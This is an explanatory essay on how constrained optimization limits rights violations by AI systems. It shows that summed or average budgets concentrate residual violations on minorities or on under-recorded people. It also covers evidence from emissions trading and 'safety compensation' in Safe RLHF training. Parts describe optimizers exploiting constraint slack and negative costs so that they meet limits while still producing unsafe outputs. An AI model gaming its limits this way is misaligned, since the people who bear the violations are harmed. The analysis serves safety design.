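# Summed, per-group and per-person limits on rights violations by AI systems, and who bears the violations that remain

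## Costs, budgets and the violations a limit allows

Constrained optimization is a method for making decisions that pursue a goal while keeping an unwanted quantity under a limit. Engineers use it for robots that must rarely fall and cars that must rarely collide. They also use it in systems that serve very many people. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a large recommender system at Google that maximizes one main objective while keeping secondary measures above minimum thresholds, or "guardrails".

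A limit can also apply to violations of people's rights. Any such limit above zero allows some violations, and each one happens to somebody. Designers can limit the total across everyone, the total within each group, or the number each person suffers. All three forms can allow the same number of violations overall, but they differ in who may bear them.

### From a right to a number

An optimizer works on numbers, so someone first has to express violations of a right as numbers. Here, a cost is a number from 0 (no violation) to 1 (full violation) that measures how far an action violates a person's right.

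*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) describes fairly explicitly how to get such numbers. It keeps to negative rights, which protect a person from outside interference, such as the right to life or the protection of property. A system of adjudication, something like a court, makes the final decision on what counts as a violation, and the AI system learns to predict its rulings. For any plan, the AI system estimates how likely the plan is to violate a right and weighs that likelihood by severity, so that a risk to someone's little finger counts for less than the same risk to a life. The result is a single number, the expected penalty. The AI system rules out any plan whose expected penalty is above a threshold and values the remaining plans less as their risk increases.

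A threshold of zero would paralyze the system, because practically every action carries some risk. Bajgar and Horenovsky still want the threshold to be extremely low. As a rough sign of the risk a society accepts from a useful technology, they cite American road traffic, which killed about 1.3 people for every 10,000 registered vehicles in 2018. They think advanced AI could do better by orders of magnitude in some applications.

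They also suggest how large the penalty should be. If R_max is the most reward the system could earn from its task, and its designers want it to respect a right whenever the chance of a violation is p or higher, the penalty for a violation should be R_max / p. With R_max at 100 and p at one in a thousand, the penalty is 100,000. A plan with a 0.2% chance of a violation then carries an expected penalty of 200, which is more than the system could earn from the task. A plan with a 0.05% chance carries an expected penalty of only 50, so the system would still choose it for a reward of 60. Even a very large penalty therefore allows some small risks when the reward is high enough. If the system underestimates the chance of a violation, people bear more violations than the designers meant to allow.

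A penalty of this kind is one term in a weighted sum, so enough helpfulness can make up for a breach of privacy. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that in some contexts no amount of helpfulness should, and that privacy and safety should then be constraints. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, finds both designs: some researchers add ethical behavior to the reward, and others represent ethics as a constraint. The two designs are more closely related than this description suggests.

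### Maximizing reward under a limit

The standard model here is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes repeated decisions: at each step the system is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. The constrained version attaches a cost to each action as well, and puts a ceiling d on the expected total:

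maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes. There can be several costs, each with its own ceiling. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the study of such problems to chapter 7 of a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman, and gives inventory management as a typical case, where the aim is to minimize total costs while keeping the shortage below a given number.

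The best policy under a cost limit may have to choose between actions at random, a general result that *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) credits to the mathematician Eitan Altman. Suppose one action has reward 0 and cost 0, another has reward 1 and cost 1, and the limit is 0.01. Always taking the second action breaks the limit and never taking it forgoes the reward, so the best policy takes it 1% of the time. If that action violates someone's right, the person faces a 1% chance of a violation, which the optimizer has calculated.

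To find the optimum, many algorithms swap the limit for a price. They maximize

reward − λ × cost

where λ is the multiplier (a Lagrange multiplier, in full), the price per unit of cost. An action that adds 5 to the reward at a cost of 1 is worth taking at a price of 4 and not worth taking at a price of 6. The algorithm then adjusts the price as it learns. When the expected cost is above d, λ goes up; when it is below d, λ comes down, though never under zero. Kushwaha and colleagues read the multiplier as the "price" of violating the constraint: a high one at the optimum means that the system is giving up a lot of reward to keep the cost down.

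A constraint therefore becomes a weighted sum. Designers can set the penalty for violations, which determines how much violation occurs, or limit the amount of violation, which determines the penalty. A limit is still better for designers who know how much violation is tolerable but not what penalty would achieve it. But within the limit, a system can still commit violations to gain reward, as it can under any weighted sum, and Zhou and colleagues wanted to rule out that trade.

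Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, define a bandit problem as a decision problem with a single state, in which the system repeatedly chooses among the same options and each option gives rewards according to its own fixed probabilities. The system does not know those probabilities in advance and can learn about an option only by trying it. Regret is the reward the system loses by not choosing the best option from the start.

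### One limit at three levels

In a small example for comparing the levels of limit, one AI system serves 1,000 people and can do its job slightly better by disclosing things they have a right to keep private. Let x_i be the probability that the system violates person i's right during the period the limit covers. Each violation has a cost of 1, no matter whose right is violated. The limit is an average probability of 1%, which allows a total expected cost of 10 across the 1,000 people.

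What differs between people is how much the system gains:

| People | Number | Gain per unit of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 980 | 1 |
| Minority, most members | 18 | 3 |
| Minority, two further members | 2 | 9 |

The example assumes these gains. Information about the minority might, for instance, be rarer and therefore more useful. The violation is equally grave for all 1,000 people, and the two at the bottom of the table have as strong a right as anyone else. With no limit, the system would set every x_i to 1, for a total gain of 980 + 54 + 18 = 1,052.

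The limit can take any of three forms when applied to the same people. Here n_g is the number of people in group g, and Σ means "add up".

| Limit | Formula | What 1% means in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Summed budget | Σ x_i ≤ B, over everyone | At most 10 for all 1,000 people together |
| Per-group limit | (Σ x_i over the members of g) / n_g ≤ d_g, for each listed group g | At most 9.8 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority |
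| Per-person limit | x_i ≤ d_i, for each person i | At most 0.01 for each person |

An average limit is a summed budget under another name, since dividing by 1,000 changes nothing about who may bear what. (Safe RLHF, a method for training language models to be helpful and harmless, has an average limit of this sort.)

At 1%, each of the three limits allows at most 10 expected violations in total. A system that meets the per-person limit also meets the per-group limits, and one that meets the per-group limits also meets the summed budget, as long as the groups cover everyone. The reverse does not hold. Ten people at x_i = 1 and 990 at zero fit the summed budget exactly. If one minority member has x_i = 0.2 and the other nineteen have zero, the minority's limit is met, although that one person's x_i is twenty times the per-person limit. Some philosophers think that one person's safety cannot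 make up for a violation of another's right, and anyone who agrees will want a per-person limit.

Each limit needs its own multiplier, so a summed budget needs one, the per-group limits in the example need two, and the per-person limits need 1,000. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) work out the per-person version for welfare instead of rights. They maximize total welfare while keeping each person's welfare above a floor. The solution is again an ordinary weighted sum, but people who would otherwise fall below their floor get more than their original weight. The same construction works with one floor per group.

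### Why a limit above zero leaves violations

If every x_i in the example is zero, the system violates nobody's right. Raising a single x_i by 0.001 increases the reward, because every violation in the example does, and brings the total cost to only 0.001 against a budget of 10. Any per-group or per-person limit above zero also allows a small enough increase. Zero violations is therefore never the optimum when violations increase the reward and the limit allows some. In the example, the system adds violations until the expected total reaches 10, so the ceiling works as a quota. The violations that still occur when the system meets its limit are called residual violations.

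In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call a constraint hard if its limit equals the lowest achievable cost, and soft if the limit is any higher. A soft constraint lets some cases run far over the limit, provided that others fall below it and the expected cost stays within the limit. The lowest achievable cost need not be zero. If Bajgar and Horenovsky are right that practically every action carries some risk, even a hard constraint will usually leave some violations.

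*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports that standard controllers allowed to break their safety rules with a certain probability actively steer into violations, because doing so lowers the quantity they are minimizing. In 1,000 simulated runs of the simplest of its four test environments, that quantity averaged 0.96 in unsafe runs and 16.38 in safe ones. The remedy was to score the controller only on its safe runs, so that violations no longer improved its score. The average of the minimized quantity over all runs then rose from 9.84 to 12.53. These are simulated control problems with no people in them, but the incentive to use the allowance is the same as in the example.

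### Expected cost and what happens to a person

Every limit so far applies to an expected cost. If x_i is 0.01, the system has a 1% chance of disclosing that person's secret. A per-person limit of 1% therefore limits each person's risk, and a person can suffer a full violation even if their risk never exceeded the limit. The period the limit covers also matters, because a 1% risk each day, independent of other days, gives about a 97% chance of at least one violation over a year.

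The gap between expected and realized cost is well known from single systems that run many times. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost of 10 is within a limit of 25, but those 10 runs each reach four times the limit. They found the same pattern in trained systems. On a simulated navigation task with a limit of 25, policies trained with a standard algorithm called CPO had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their runs averaged 139.

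The multiplier is part of the explanation, because its updates depend only on the difference between the mean cost and the limit. Two policies with the same mean cost therefore get the same correction, however differently they spread their costs across runs. A summed budget likewise treats two policies with the same total violations alike, however differently they spread those violations across people.

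Stronger-sounding guarantees can have the same gap. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a high-probability safety guarantee for every policy the system tries while it learns, but the guarantee covers each policy's expected cost, so a single run may still go over the limit. A chance constraint instead caps the probability that a run's cost passes some threshold. This is harder to work with, according to *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), because whether a policy is acceptable then depends on rare events rather than an average.

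In the example, suppose that every x_i is 0.01, so that the summed budget, the per-group limits and the per-person limits all hold. If the 1,000 chances are independent, the system will violate the rights of around 10 people, with about a 42% chance of more than 10. If they all depend on one event, such as a leak of the whole database, there is a 99% chance that the system violates no one's rights and a 1% chance that it violates the rights of all 1,000 people at once. Each person's expected cost is the same in both cases.

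## How an optimizer spends one summed budget

Under a summed budget, the system in the running example may cause 10 expected violations among 1,000 people. The budget doesn't restrict who bears them, so the system picks the people whose rights it gains the most reward by violating.

### Ranking people by gain per unit of cost

Let g_i be the system's gain from fully violating person i's right, and c_i the cost it records when it does so. Every c_i in the running example is 1, but costs can differ, because some violations are graver than others or because the records are poor. The system's problem is then

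maximize Σ g_i x_i subject to Σ c_i x_i ≤ B, with each x_i between 0 and 1

Mathematicians call this the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag that has a weight limit with divisible goods, such as spices. The best method is to pack the spice with the highest value per kilogram first and work down the list until the bag is full. Here the budget is the weight limit, the recorded cost is the weight, and g_i / c_i is the value per kilogram.

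A swap shows why this works. Suppose the system starts by giving everyone a 1% risk. It then takes 0.01 of a violation away from a majority member, whose ratio is 1, and adds it to a minority member whose ratio is 9. The total stays at 10 and the reward rises by 0.08. More generally, moving a small amount of cost ε from person j to person i changes the reward by

ε × (g_i/c_i − g_j/c_j)

which is positive whenever i ranks higher than j. The system can keep making such swaps as long as someone with a higher ratio has an x_i below 1 while someone with a lower ratio has an x_i above 0. At the optimum no such pair remains, so everyone above some cutoff has an x_i of 1 and everyone below it has an x_i of 0. Whatever is left of the budget goes to people exactly at the cutoff. The system can hand it out one person at a time, so at most one person needs an x_i in between. (All this assumes positive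 costs. If costs could be negative, some people's safety margins would add to the budget for violating others.)

In the running example, the system begins with the two minority members whose gain is 9. They use 2 units of the budget and add 18 to the total gain. The remaining 8 units go to the eighteen members whose gain is 3, which adds another 24. The total gain is 42, and all 10 expected violations fall on the 20 minority members. Their average rate of violation is 50%, the majority's is 0%, and the rate for the whole population is the 1% that the limit allows.

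The same method gives the answer for other budgets:

| Budget | Violations among the two with gain 9 | Among the eighteen with gain 3 | Among the majority | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 42 |
| 20 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 72 |
| 30 | 2 | 18 | 10 | 82 |

A stricter limit helps the people at the top of the ranking last. Cutting the budget from 10 to 2 removes 80% of the violations but leaves the two people with gain 9 exactly as badly off. No one in the majority has their right violated until the budget passes 20, when the system is already violating the right of every minority member. An average limit of 1% also allows a larger total as the population grows, so if a minority stays small, the system can end up violating every member's right without anyone relaxing the limit.

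Spending the budget this way reaches any given reward with the fewest recorded violations. To gain a reward of 42 from the majority alone, the system would have to violate 42 people's rights instead of 10. Someone who thinks that only the number of violations matters, and not who suffers them, should want the system to concentrate them this way.

### The same ranking from a price

With the multiplier λ in place of the limit, the system maximizes

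Σ (g_i − λc_i) x_i

Each person has their own term in this sum, so the system can decide about each person separately. It violates a person's right if their ratio g_i / c_i is above the price, and doesn't if the ratio is below it. At a price of 10, it violates nobody's rights. At a price of 5, it violates the rights of the two people with gain 9, and at a price of 2, it violates the rights of all 20 minority members.

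The penalty per violation that fits a budget of 10 is exactly 3. An algorithm that adjusts the penalty as it learns will keep it hovering around 3, because the system commits 2 violations when the penalty is just above 3 and 20 when it is just below. For violations to average 10, the penalty has to be below 3 for 4/9 of the time, because 4/9 × 20 + 5/9 × 2 = 10. Over a long run, the system therefore violates the rights of the two people at the top all the time and those of the other eighteen people 4/9 of the time, and never violates those of the majority.

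A fixed penalty, such as the one Bajgar and Horenovsky propose, produces the same ranking as a limit. However, a fixed penalty above 9 would protect everyone in the example, whereas under a limit of 10 the algorithm would lower a penalty that high until the gain from some violations exceeded it.

The same rule applies to decisions made over many steps. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (Sun and Pappas, 2026) studies a scheduler that decides which of several sensors, if any, may transmit at each moment, with limits on how often they transmit. At fixed prices, one optimal scheduler stays idle unless a transmission reduces present and future errors by more than its price. The study doesn't involve people, but a system that weighs violations over time would likewise compare everything it gains from a violation, now and later, with the violation's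 price.

### How much chance an optimal policy needs

The result that at most one person needs a partial violation is a special case of a general theorem about constrained Markov decision processes. If such a process has finitely many states and actions, discounts future rewards and costs at a constant rate, and has K cost limits that some policy can meet, then some optimal policy has at most K randomizations. Each action beyond the first that a policy sometimes takes in a state counts as one randomization.

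The proof treats the problem as a linear program, in which both the goal and the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are the frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state, known as occupation measures. *Discounted Continuous-Time Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces* (Guo and Song, 2011) uses the same technique for a much more general class of problems. A linear program of this kind has an optimal solution with no more nonzero unknowns than constraints. It has one constraint for each state, which balances the visits into that state against the visits out of it, and one for each of the K limits. Every state that the policy visits needs at least one action, so at most K nonzero unknowns remain for extra actions.

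Sun and Pappas prove a related result for their scheduler. An optimal policy can be a mixture of deterministic policies, and the mixture needs at most one more policy than there are independent limits. With a single budget, two policies are enough. In the running example, the first violates the rights of the top two people, and the second violates the rights of all 20 minority members. Using the second with probability 4/9 and the first otherwise gives an expected cost of 10 and an expected gain of 42. Violating the rights of the top two and a fixed eight of the other eighteen minority members gives the same cost and gain. A summed budget treats these arrangements as equal, even though one random draw decides the outcome for all eighteen in the first, while eight of them are certain to have their rights violated in the second.

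The theorem's implications for people depend on what a state represents. If each state is one person's case, a single budget requires randomizing the treatment of at most one person. Everyone else can face either a certain violation or no risk at all. Giving all 1,000 people the same 1% risk would take 1,000 randomizations, so designers should not expect one limit by itself to produce an even spread of risk.

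The theorem does not imply that few people suffer violations, because a policy without any randomness can violate everyone's right if the budget is large enough. A single randomization can also affect thousands of people if it occurs in a state like "a user asks about an illness". And the theorem guarantees only that some optimal policy has few randomizations, so other optimal policies may have many.

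### Who comes first in the ranking

A violation can have a high ratio because its gain is large. A hospital's AI system designed to improve diagnoses gains most from the records of patients with rare diseases. A company's AI system designed to protect the company's reputation gains most by silencing the one employee who knows about a defect. The people most at risk are those whose rights most obstruct the goal. They are often the people for whom the right matters most, because a right to speak, for example, mainly protects people whom someone wants to silence.

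A person can also rank high because the system records little of the harm it does them. Suppose that 50 majority members rarely notice or report disclosures, so the system records only a tenth of the harm it does them. Each still brings a gain of 1, but with a recorded harm of 0.1, which gives a ratio of 10 and ranks them above everyone else. The system violates the rights of all 50 for a recorded harm of 5, uses 2 units of the budget on the two people with gain 9, and uses the remaining 3 on three of the eighteen. It reports a total of 10, which meets the limit, but it has actually violated the rights of 55 people, or 5.5% of the population, and its gain has risen from 42 to 77. Under-recording therefore draws violations toward the people it affects and makes the limit looser than it looks. A harm that nobody records uses none of the budget, so the system will inflict it for any gain.

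This could happen without anyone intending it. For instance, if some people seldom bring cases, the AI system in Bajgar and Horenovsky's scheme may have few rulings in their favor to learn from and may predict low costs for violating their rights. Estimation errors have a similar effect, even when they cancel out over the whole population. Underestimating someone's cost moves them up the ranking and overestimating it moves them down, so the system will tend to select people whose costs it has underestimated.

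### When the violations spread out

Violations become concentrated because the problem is linear and the system can single people out. Without these conditions, violations can fall much more evenly under the same budget.

The gain from each further disclosure may diminish. To model this, let x_i be the share of a person's secrets that the system discloses rather than a risk, since the expected gain from a risk is proportional to the risk. Let the gain be g_i√x_i, so that the first secrets are the most useful. The system then discloses something about everyone, up to the point where one more disclosure would bring the same extra gain per unit of budget from each person. With a budget of 10, each x_i is proportional to the square of g_i. The system discloses about 0.8% of each majority member's secrets, 6.9% for each of the eighteen, and 62% for each of the two at the top. The minority's average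 is now 12.4%, which is far below 50% but still 16 times the majority's.

Gains can also diminish from one person to the next. If the minority members' information is similar, the first few disclosures may supply most of what the system can use, and it will then disclose the majority's information instead. This lightens the burden on the minority as a group, but each member whose information is disclosed still suffers a full violation.

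If all 1,000 people had a gain of 1, ten certain violations and a 1% risk for everyone would be equally good for the system, and the result would depend on the software. The simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, moves between corner solutions and would give ten people a violation probability of 1 and the other 990 a probability of 0. Interior-point methods, which approach the optimum from inside the set of permitted solutions, tend to return something close to an even spread. But if ten people's gains were greater by even a thousandth, all the violations would fall on them.

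A system that cannot tell people apart has to treat them alike. In the running example, it would set every x_i to 0.01 and gain 10.52, about a quarter of what it would gain if it could choose individuals. If it can identify only who belongs to the minority, where the average gain is 3.6, it can give each minority member a 50% risk and gain 36.

Hiding group membership may not be enough either, because other data can stand in for it. Suppose ten majority members and ten minority members live in one postal district, and these ten minority members have the average gain of 3.6. A system that knows only who lives there would spend its whole budget on the district, giving each resident a 50% risk. The minority's rate would be 25% and the majority's about 0.5%.

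### Pollution permits as a test

Pollution trading provides real-world evidence about a single summed limit. A regulator caps total emissions and issues a matching number of permits, which factories can buy and sell. A factory buys a permit if cutting another ton of emissions would cost more than the permit price, and if cutting costs less, it cuts and sells its spare permits. The permit price corresponds to the multiplier, and in theory the factories together meet the cap at the lowest total cost. The cap does not determine where the remaining emissions occur or who breathes them.

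The likeness is imperfect because smoke from one chimney reaches thousands of people, so a factory cannot single anyone out. Each further cut also usually costs more than the last, which is the case of diminishing gains, so factories will tend to reduce their emissions partway. Emissions should still stay highest where cuts are most expensive, regardless of who lives there.

*Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* (Hernandez-Cortes and Meng, 2020) considers two factories, one upwind of a disadvantaged community and one upwind of a better-off community. If the cost of cutting pollution rises more steeply at the factory upwind of the disadvantaged community, that factory cuts less and the gap in exposure widens. If it rises less steeply there, the gap narrows. Researchers can rarely observe these costs, so they cannot predict whether a market will widen or narrow the gap.

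#### RECLAIM

Southern California started its Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) in 1994 to reduce nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide around Los Angeles. It covered 392 facilities, which produced over 65% of the nitrogen oxides from the region's stationary sources. In *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011) compared 212 of these facilities with others that remained under conventional regulation and were either elsewhere in California or too small for the program. They matched each RECLAIM facility to three in the same industry with similar past emissions, from a pool of 1,222. Between the early 1990s and 2004–2005, nitrogen oxide emissions fell by about 20% more at the RECLAIM facilities than at their matches.

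They then tested whether the size of this extra reduction depended on the neighborhood's income or minority share, and found no statistically significant link over the whole period. The plain averages look less equal. Weighted by the number of people living within a mile, the extra reduction per facility was 49 tons a year for high-income residents and 7 for low-income residents, and 34 for white residents, 14 for Black residents and 9 for Hispanic residents. With about 200 facilities, some of them very large, the lack of a significant link is weak evidence that the benefits were equal. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that no racial or income group saw a significant increase in emissions because of trading. Fowlie and colleagues found a few neighborhoods with higher emissions than conventional rules would have produced, but these had somewhat higher incomes and fewer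 minority residents than average.

Later work on RECLAIM points to unequal gains. Mansur and Sheriff (2019), in *Do Pollution Markets Harm Low Income and Minority Communities?*, found that trading benefited every demographic group and made the overall distribution of emissions more equitable, but that upper-income and white residents still had the more favorable distributions. Grainger and Ruangmas modeled how the air carries pollution and found that high-income neighborhoods benefited more than low-income ones. They also found that, at a given income, Black residents benefited more than white residents, while Hispanic residents benefited less.

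RECLAIM is an imperfect example of a single cap, however. To prevent local hotspots, the regulator divided the region into two zones. Facilities in the coastal zone, where the air was generally worse, could buy permits only from other coastal facilities. The cap also exceeded actual emissions until 1999, so for the first five years it hardly forced anyone to choose where to cut.

#### California's carbon market

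California's greenhouse gas market, which began in 2013, limits local exposure even less. Greenhouse gases do the same damage wherever a factory releases them, but burning fuel also releases soot and nitrogen oxides, which harm people nearby. The carbon cap does not count these pollutants, so in the running example they would be a harm recorded as zero, although separate air-quality rules do restrict them.

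*Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues, 2018) compared emissions from the regulated facilities in 2011–2012 with those in 2013–2015. Greenhouse gas emissions rose at 52% of the facilities. Among neighborhoods within 2.5 miles of a facility, the median share of people of color was 79% where nearby greenhouse gas emissions had risen and 68% where they had fallen. The state classed 47% of the neighborhoods with increases as disadvantaged, compared with 31% of those with decreases. Local pollution tended to rise and fall with greenhouse gas emissions. When a facility's greenhouse gas emissions changed by 1%, its fine particle emissions changed by 0.66% on average.

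This before-and-after comparison has no control group of unregulated facilities, so it cannot separate the effect of trading from other changes in the economy. Cushing and colleagues think the early cap was too generous because the recession had already lowered emissions when the program began. Companies could also meet part of their obligation with credits from forestry and other projects, most of them outside California. Most of the overall reduction came from importing less carbon-intensive electricity, which does not reduce pollution for people who live beside a Californian refinery.

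Hernandez-Cortes and Meng found a more favorable result when they compared 106 regulated facilities with 226 unregulated ones from 2008 to 2017, using a weather-based model to trace where the pollution went. The program reduced greenhouse gases from the regulated facilities by 9% a year between 2012 and 2017, and local pollutants by 3% to 5%. The gap in exposure between disadvantaged and other areas had been growing before 2013, but then shrank by 7% a year for fine particles, 6% for coarser particles and 10% for nitrogen oxides, returning to roughly its 2008 level.

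It is fairly safe to conclude that the gap stopped growing at its earlier pace, but much less safe to conclude that it shrank. If the trend had stayed the same, the probability of estimates at least this far from zero would have been between 0.3% and 6%, depending on the pollutant. If the gap had stayed constant after 2013, the corresponding probabilities would be 16% to 25%.

The two studies also cover very different facilities. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng left out power plants and refineries, because other climate rules applied to them, and the largest of the remaining emitters. Their main sample accounts for only 5% of California's reported greenhouse gas emissions. *Environmental Justice and Carbon Pricing* (2023) objects that power plants and refineries produced three-quarters of the emissions under the program. It describes three refineries and two gas-fired power plants that each increased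 emissions of at least one major local pollutant, in areas where people of color made up 58% to 88% of the population. When Hernandez-Cortes and Meng added facilities subject to the other climate rules, they found similar changes in the gap but could no longer say how much of the change was due to the carbon market.

A more basic difficulty is that their main model estimates one percentage reduction for all regulated facilities. If every facility cuts its emissions by the same percentage and the weather stays the same, every community's exposure to them falls by that percentage, and so does the gap between communities. An estimate of lower emissions therefore leads almost automatically to an estimate of a narrower gap. *Not So Clear* (2023) makes the related criticism that the model is poorly suited to capturing differences in how individual facilities responded, which are the subject of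 the dispute. It also reports that the results shift when the sample includes only facilities with data from both before and after 2013, and it treats the question as unsettled. When Hernandez-Cortes and Meng let the reduction vary with a facility's size, the change in the gap stayed much the same, but size is a poor substitute for the cost of cutting emissions, which determines who buys permits.

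The favorable and unfavorable findings can both be true. The average gap may have narrowed while the places where emissions rose were still disproportionately disadvantaged, and Hernandez-Cortes and Meng also found a few disadvantaged areas in Los Angeles County where the gap widened. Neither carbon-market study supports the claim that a single cap always pushes pollution onto the disadvantaged, and the knapsack result does not predict that it would. To test the ranking directly, researchers would need to know each facility's cost of cutting another ton and check whether emissions stayed where that cost was highest.

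## When some people's safety margins offset violations against others

So far every cost has been zero or positive, so a person whose right the system fully respects adds nothing to the total. Some real systems score harm on a scale that includes negative values, and give a very cautious action a negative cost. If designers then limit the sum or the average, caution toward one person can offset a violation of someone else's right.

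In the running example, suppose the system can take a needless precaution with a majority member, such as refusing to discuss even public facts about them, and that this adds −0.1 to the violation total. Doing so with 100 people lowers the total by 10. The system can then commit 20 violations against the minority instead of 10, and the total is still 20 − 10 = 10. Its gain from violations rises from 42 to 72, so it comes out ahead if each precaution reduces its reward by less than 0.3. The 100 people didn't need the precautions, because the system wasn't violating their rights anyway.

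The multiplier leads to the same figure. With a multiplier of 3, an action with a cost of −0.1 adds 0.3 to the optimizer's score, so making a safe action safer raises the score. A budget of 10 caps the violations at 10 when no cost is negative, but otherwise the number it allows depends on how much negative cost the system can accumulate.

### The average limit in language-model training

This can happen when language models are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) split this score in two. Their crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any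 of 14 categories of harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

The cost model places the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero. It estimates the probability that a response is unsafe as

1 / (1 + e^(−C))

where C is the response's cost. A cost of 0 means even odds, a positive cost means that the response is probably unsafe, and a negative cost means that it is probably safe.

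Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit so that every response to every prompt must have a cost of at most zero. They then replaced it with a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible response is safe. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives much the same reason for the average limits in many later methods. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the average version the standard objective for constrained RLHF.

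In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use two prompts to show the problem. A model's response to the first has a cost of −10, and its response to the second has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

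Under the probability formula, a cost of 5 means a 99.3% chance that the response is unsafe, a cost of −5 means a 0.7% chance, and a cost of −10 means a chance of about 0.005%. Moving a response from −5 to −10 therefore removes less than one percentage point of risk, but it lowers the total cost by 5, which is enough to offset a response that is almost certainly unsafe.

### Setting negative costs to zero

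The repair is to replace each cost C with

C⁺ = max(C, 0)

so that a safe response counts as zero however safe it is. Peng and colleagues call this rectification. In the two-prompt example the rectified costs are 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 breaks a limit of zero. An average of numbers that are never negative can be zero only if all of them are zero, so a limit of zero on the average rectified cost is equivalent to the strict limit that Dai and colleagues gave up.

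Their algorithm, Rectified Policy Optimization, repeats four steps:

1. The language model responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score each response.
2. The algorithm sorts the responses into safe ones (C ≤ 0) and unsafe ones (C > 0).
3. It updates the language model. Safe responses push the model only toward helpfulness. Unsafe responses push it toward both helpfulness and lower cost, with weights of 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), apart from fixed scaling factors.
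4. It raises the penalty λ in proportion to the batch's average rectified cost, up to a maximum.

The penalty weight λ never falls, because the average rectified cost is never negative. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, a run of very cautious responses lowers λ, which reduces the penalty for later violations. Earlier caution can therefore offset them, so compensation can also occur over time. A high λ doesn't make a safe model needlessly timid, because λ multiplies zero once every response is safe.

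Peng and colleagues do not regard λ as a Lagrange multiplier, because the usual theory of multipliers may not apply. That theory relies on Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have an average cost strictly below the limit. If the condition holds, penalizing the cost with some finite weight leads to the same optimum as imposing the limit. The original costs easily satisfy this condition when the limit on their average is zero, since a model that refuses every request will usually have an average far below zero. No model can bring an average rectified cost below zero, so the condition fails when the same limit is applied to rectified costs.

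Suppose that disclosing a share x of someone's secrets produces a gain of √x and a violation of size x, and that the limit on violations is zero. If the penalty is λ per unit of violation, the optimizer discloses a share of 1/(4λ²), which is 0.25% when λ is 10 and 0.0025% when λ is 100. No finite penalty reduces the share to zero. In the running example, where gains are proportional to violations, any penalty above 9 per unit would reduce violations to zero.

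### Results on two small models

Peng and colleagues trained two models, Alpaca-7B (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.2-3B (3 billion). Both were small when they came out, in 2023 and 2024, and are far behind the models of late 2026. The cost model that guided the training also scored the responses to test prompts. In addition, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate responses, mostly to other prompts, from 1 to 10, and counted ratings above 5 as safe.

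| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, rectified | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

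The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost 7 units below its limit of zero, yet nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe. The two Alpaca models had similar average costs, but 9.42% of responses were unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with 3.92% with rectification. Helpfulness, measured by average reward, rose slightly during training with rectification, by 1.01 for Alpaca and 0.16 for Llama, but fell by 0.71 and 1.20 under Safe RLHF.

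Rectification may not explain the whole difference. On Llama, the rectified run used a learning rate two and a half times that of the Safe RLHF run, so it may have moved further from the starting model. Its much lower average cost fits that explanation. On Alpaca, the comparison used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released, so the two runs were not matched. GPT-4o's much lower percentages suggest that the cost model scores responses too leniently, although GPT-4o ranks the two methods in the same order.

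An experiment with Alpaca-7B gives better evidence of compensation. At the start, the model's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Over five repetitions, training with the average limit hardly improved its safety, and about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end. With rectification, only a few responses in each batch of 128 were unsafe.

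### High-confidence, certifiable and tail-weighted versions

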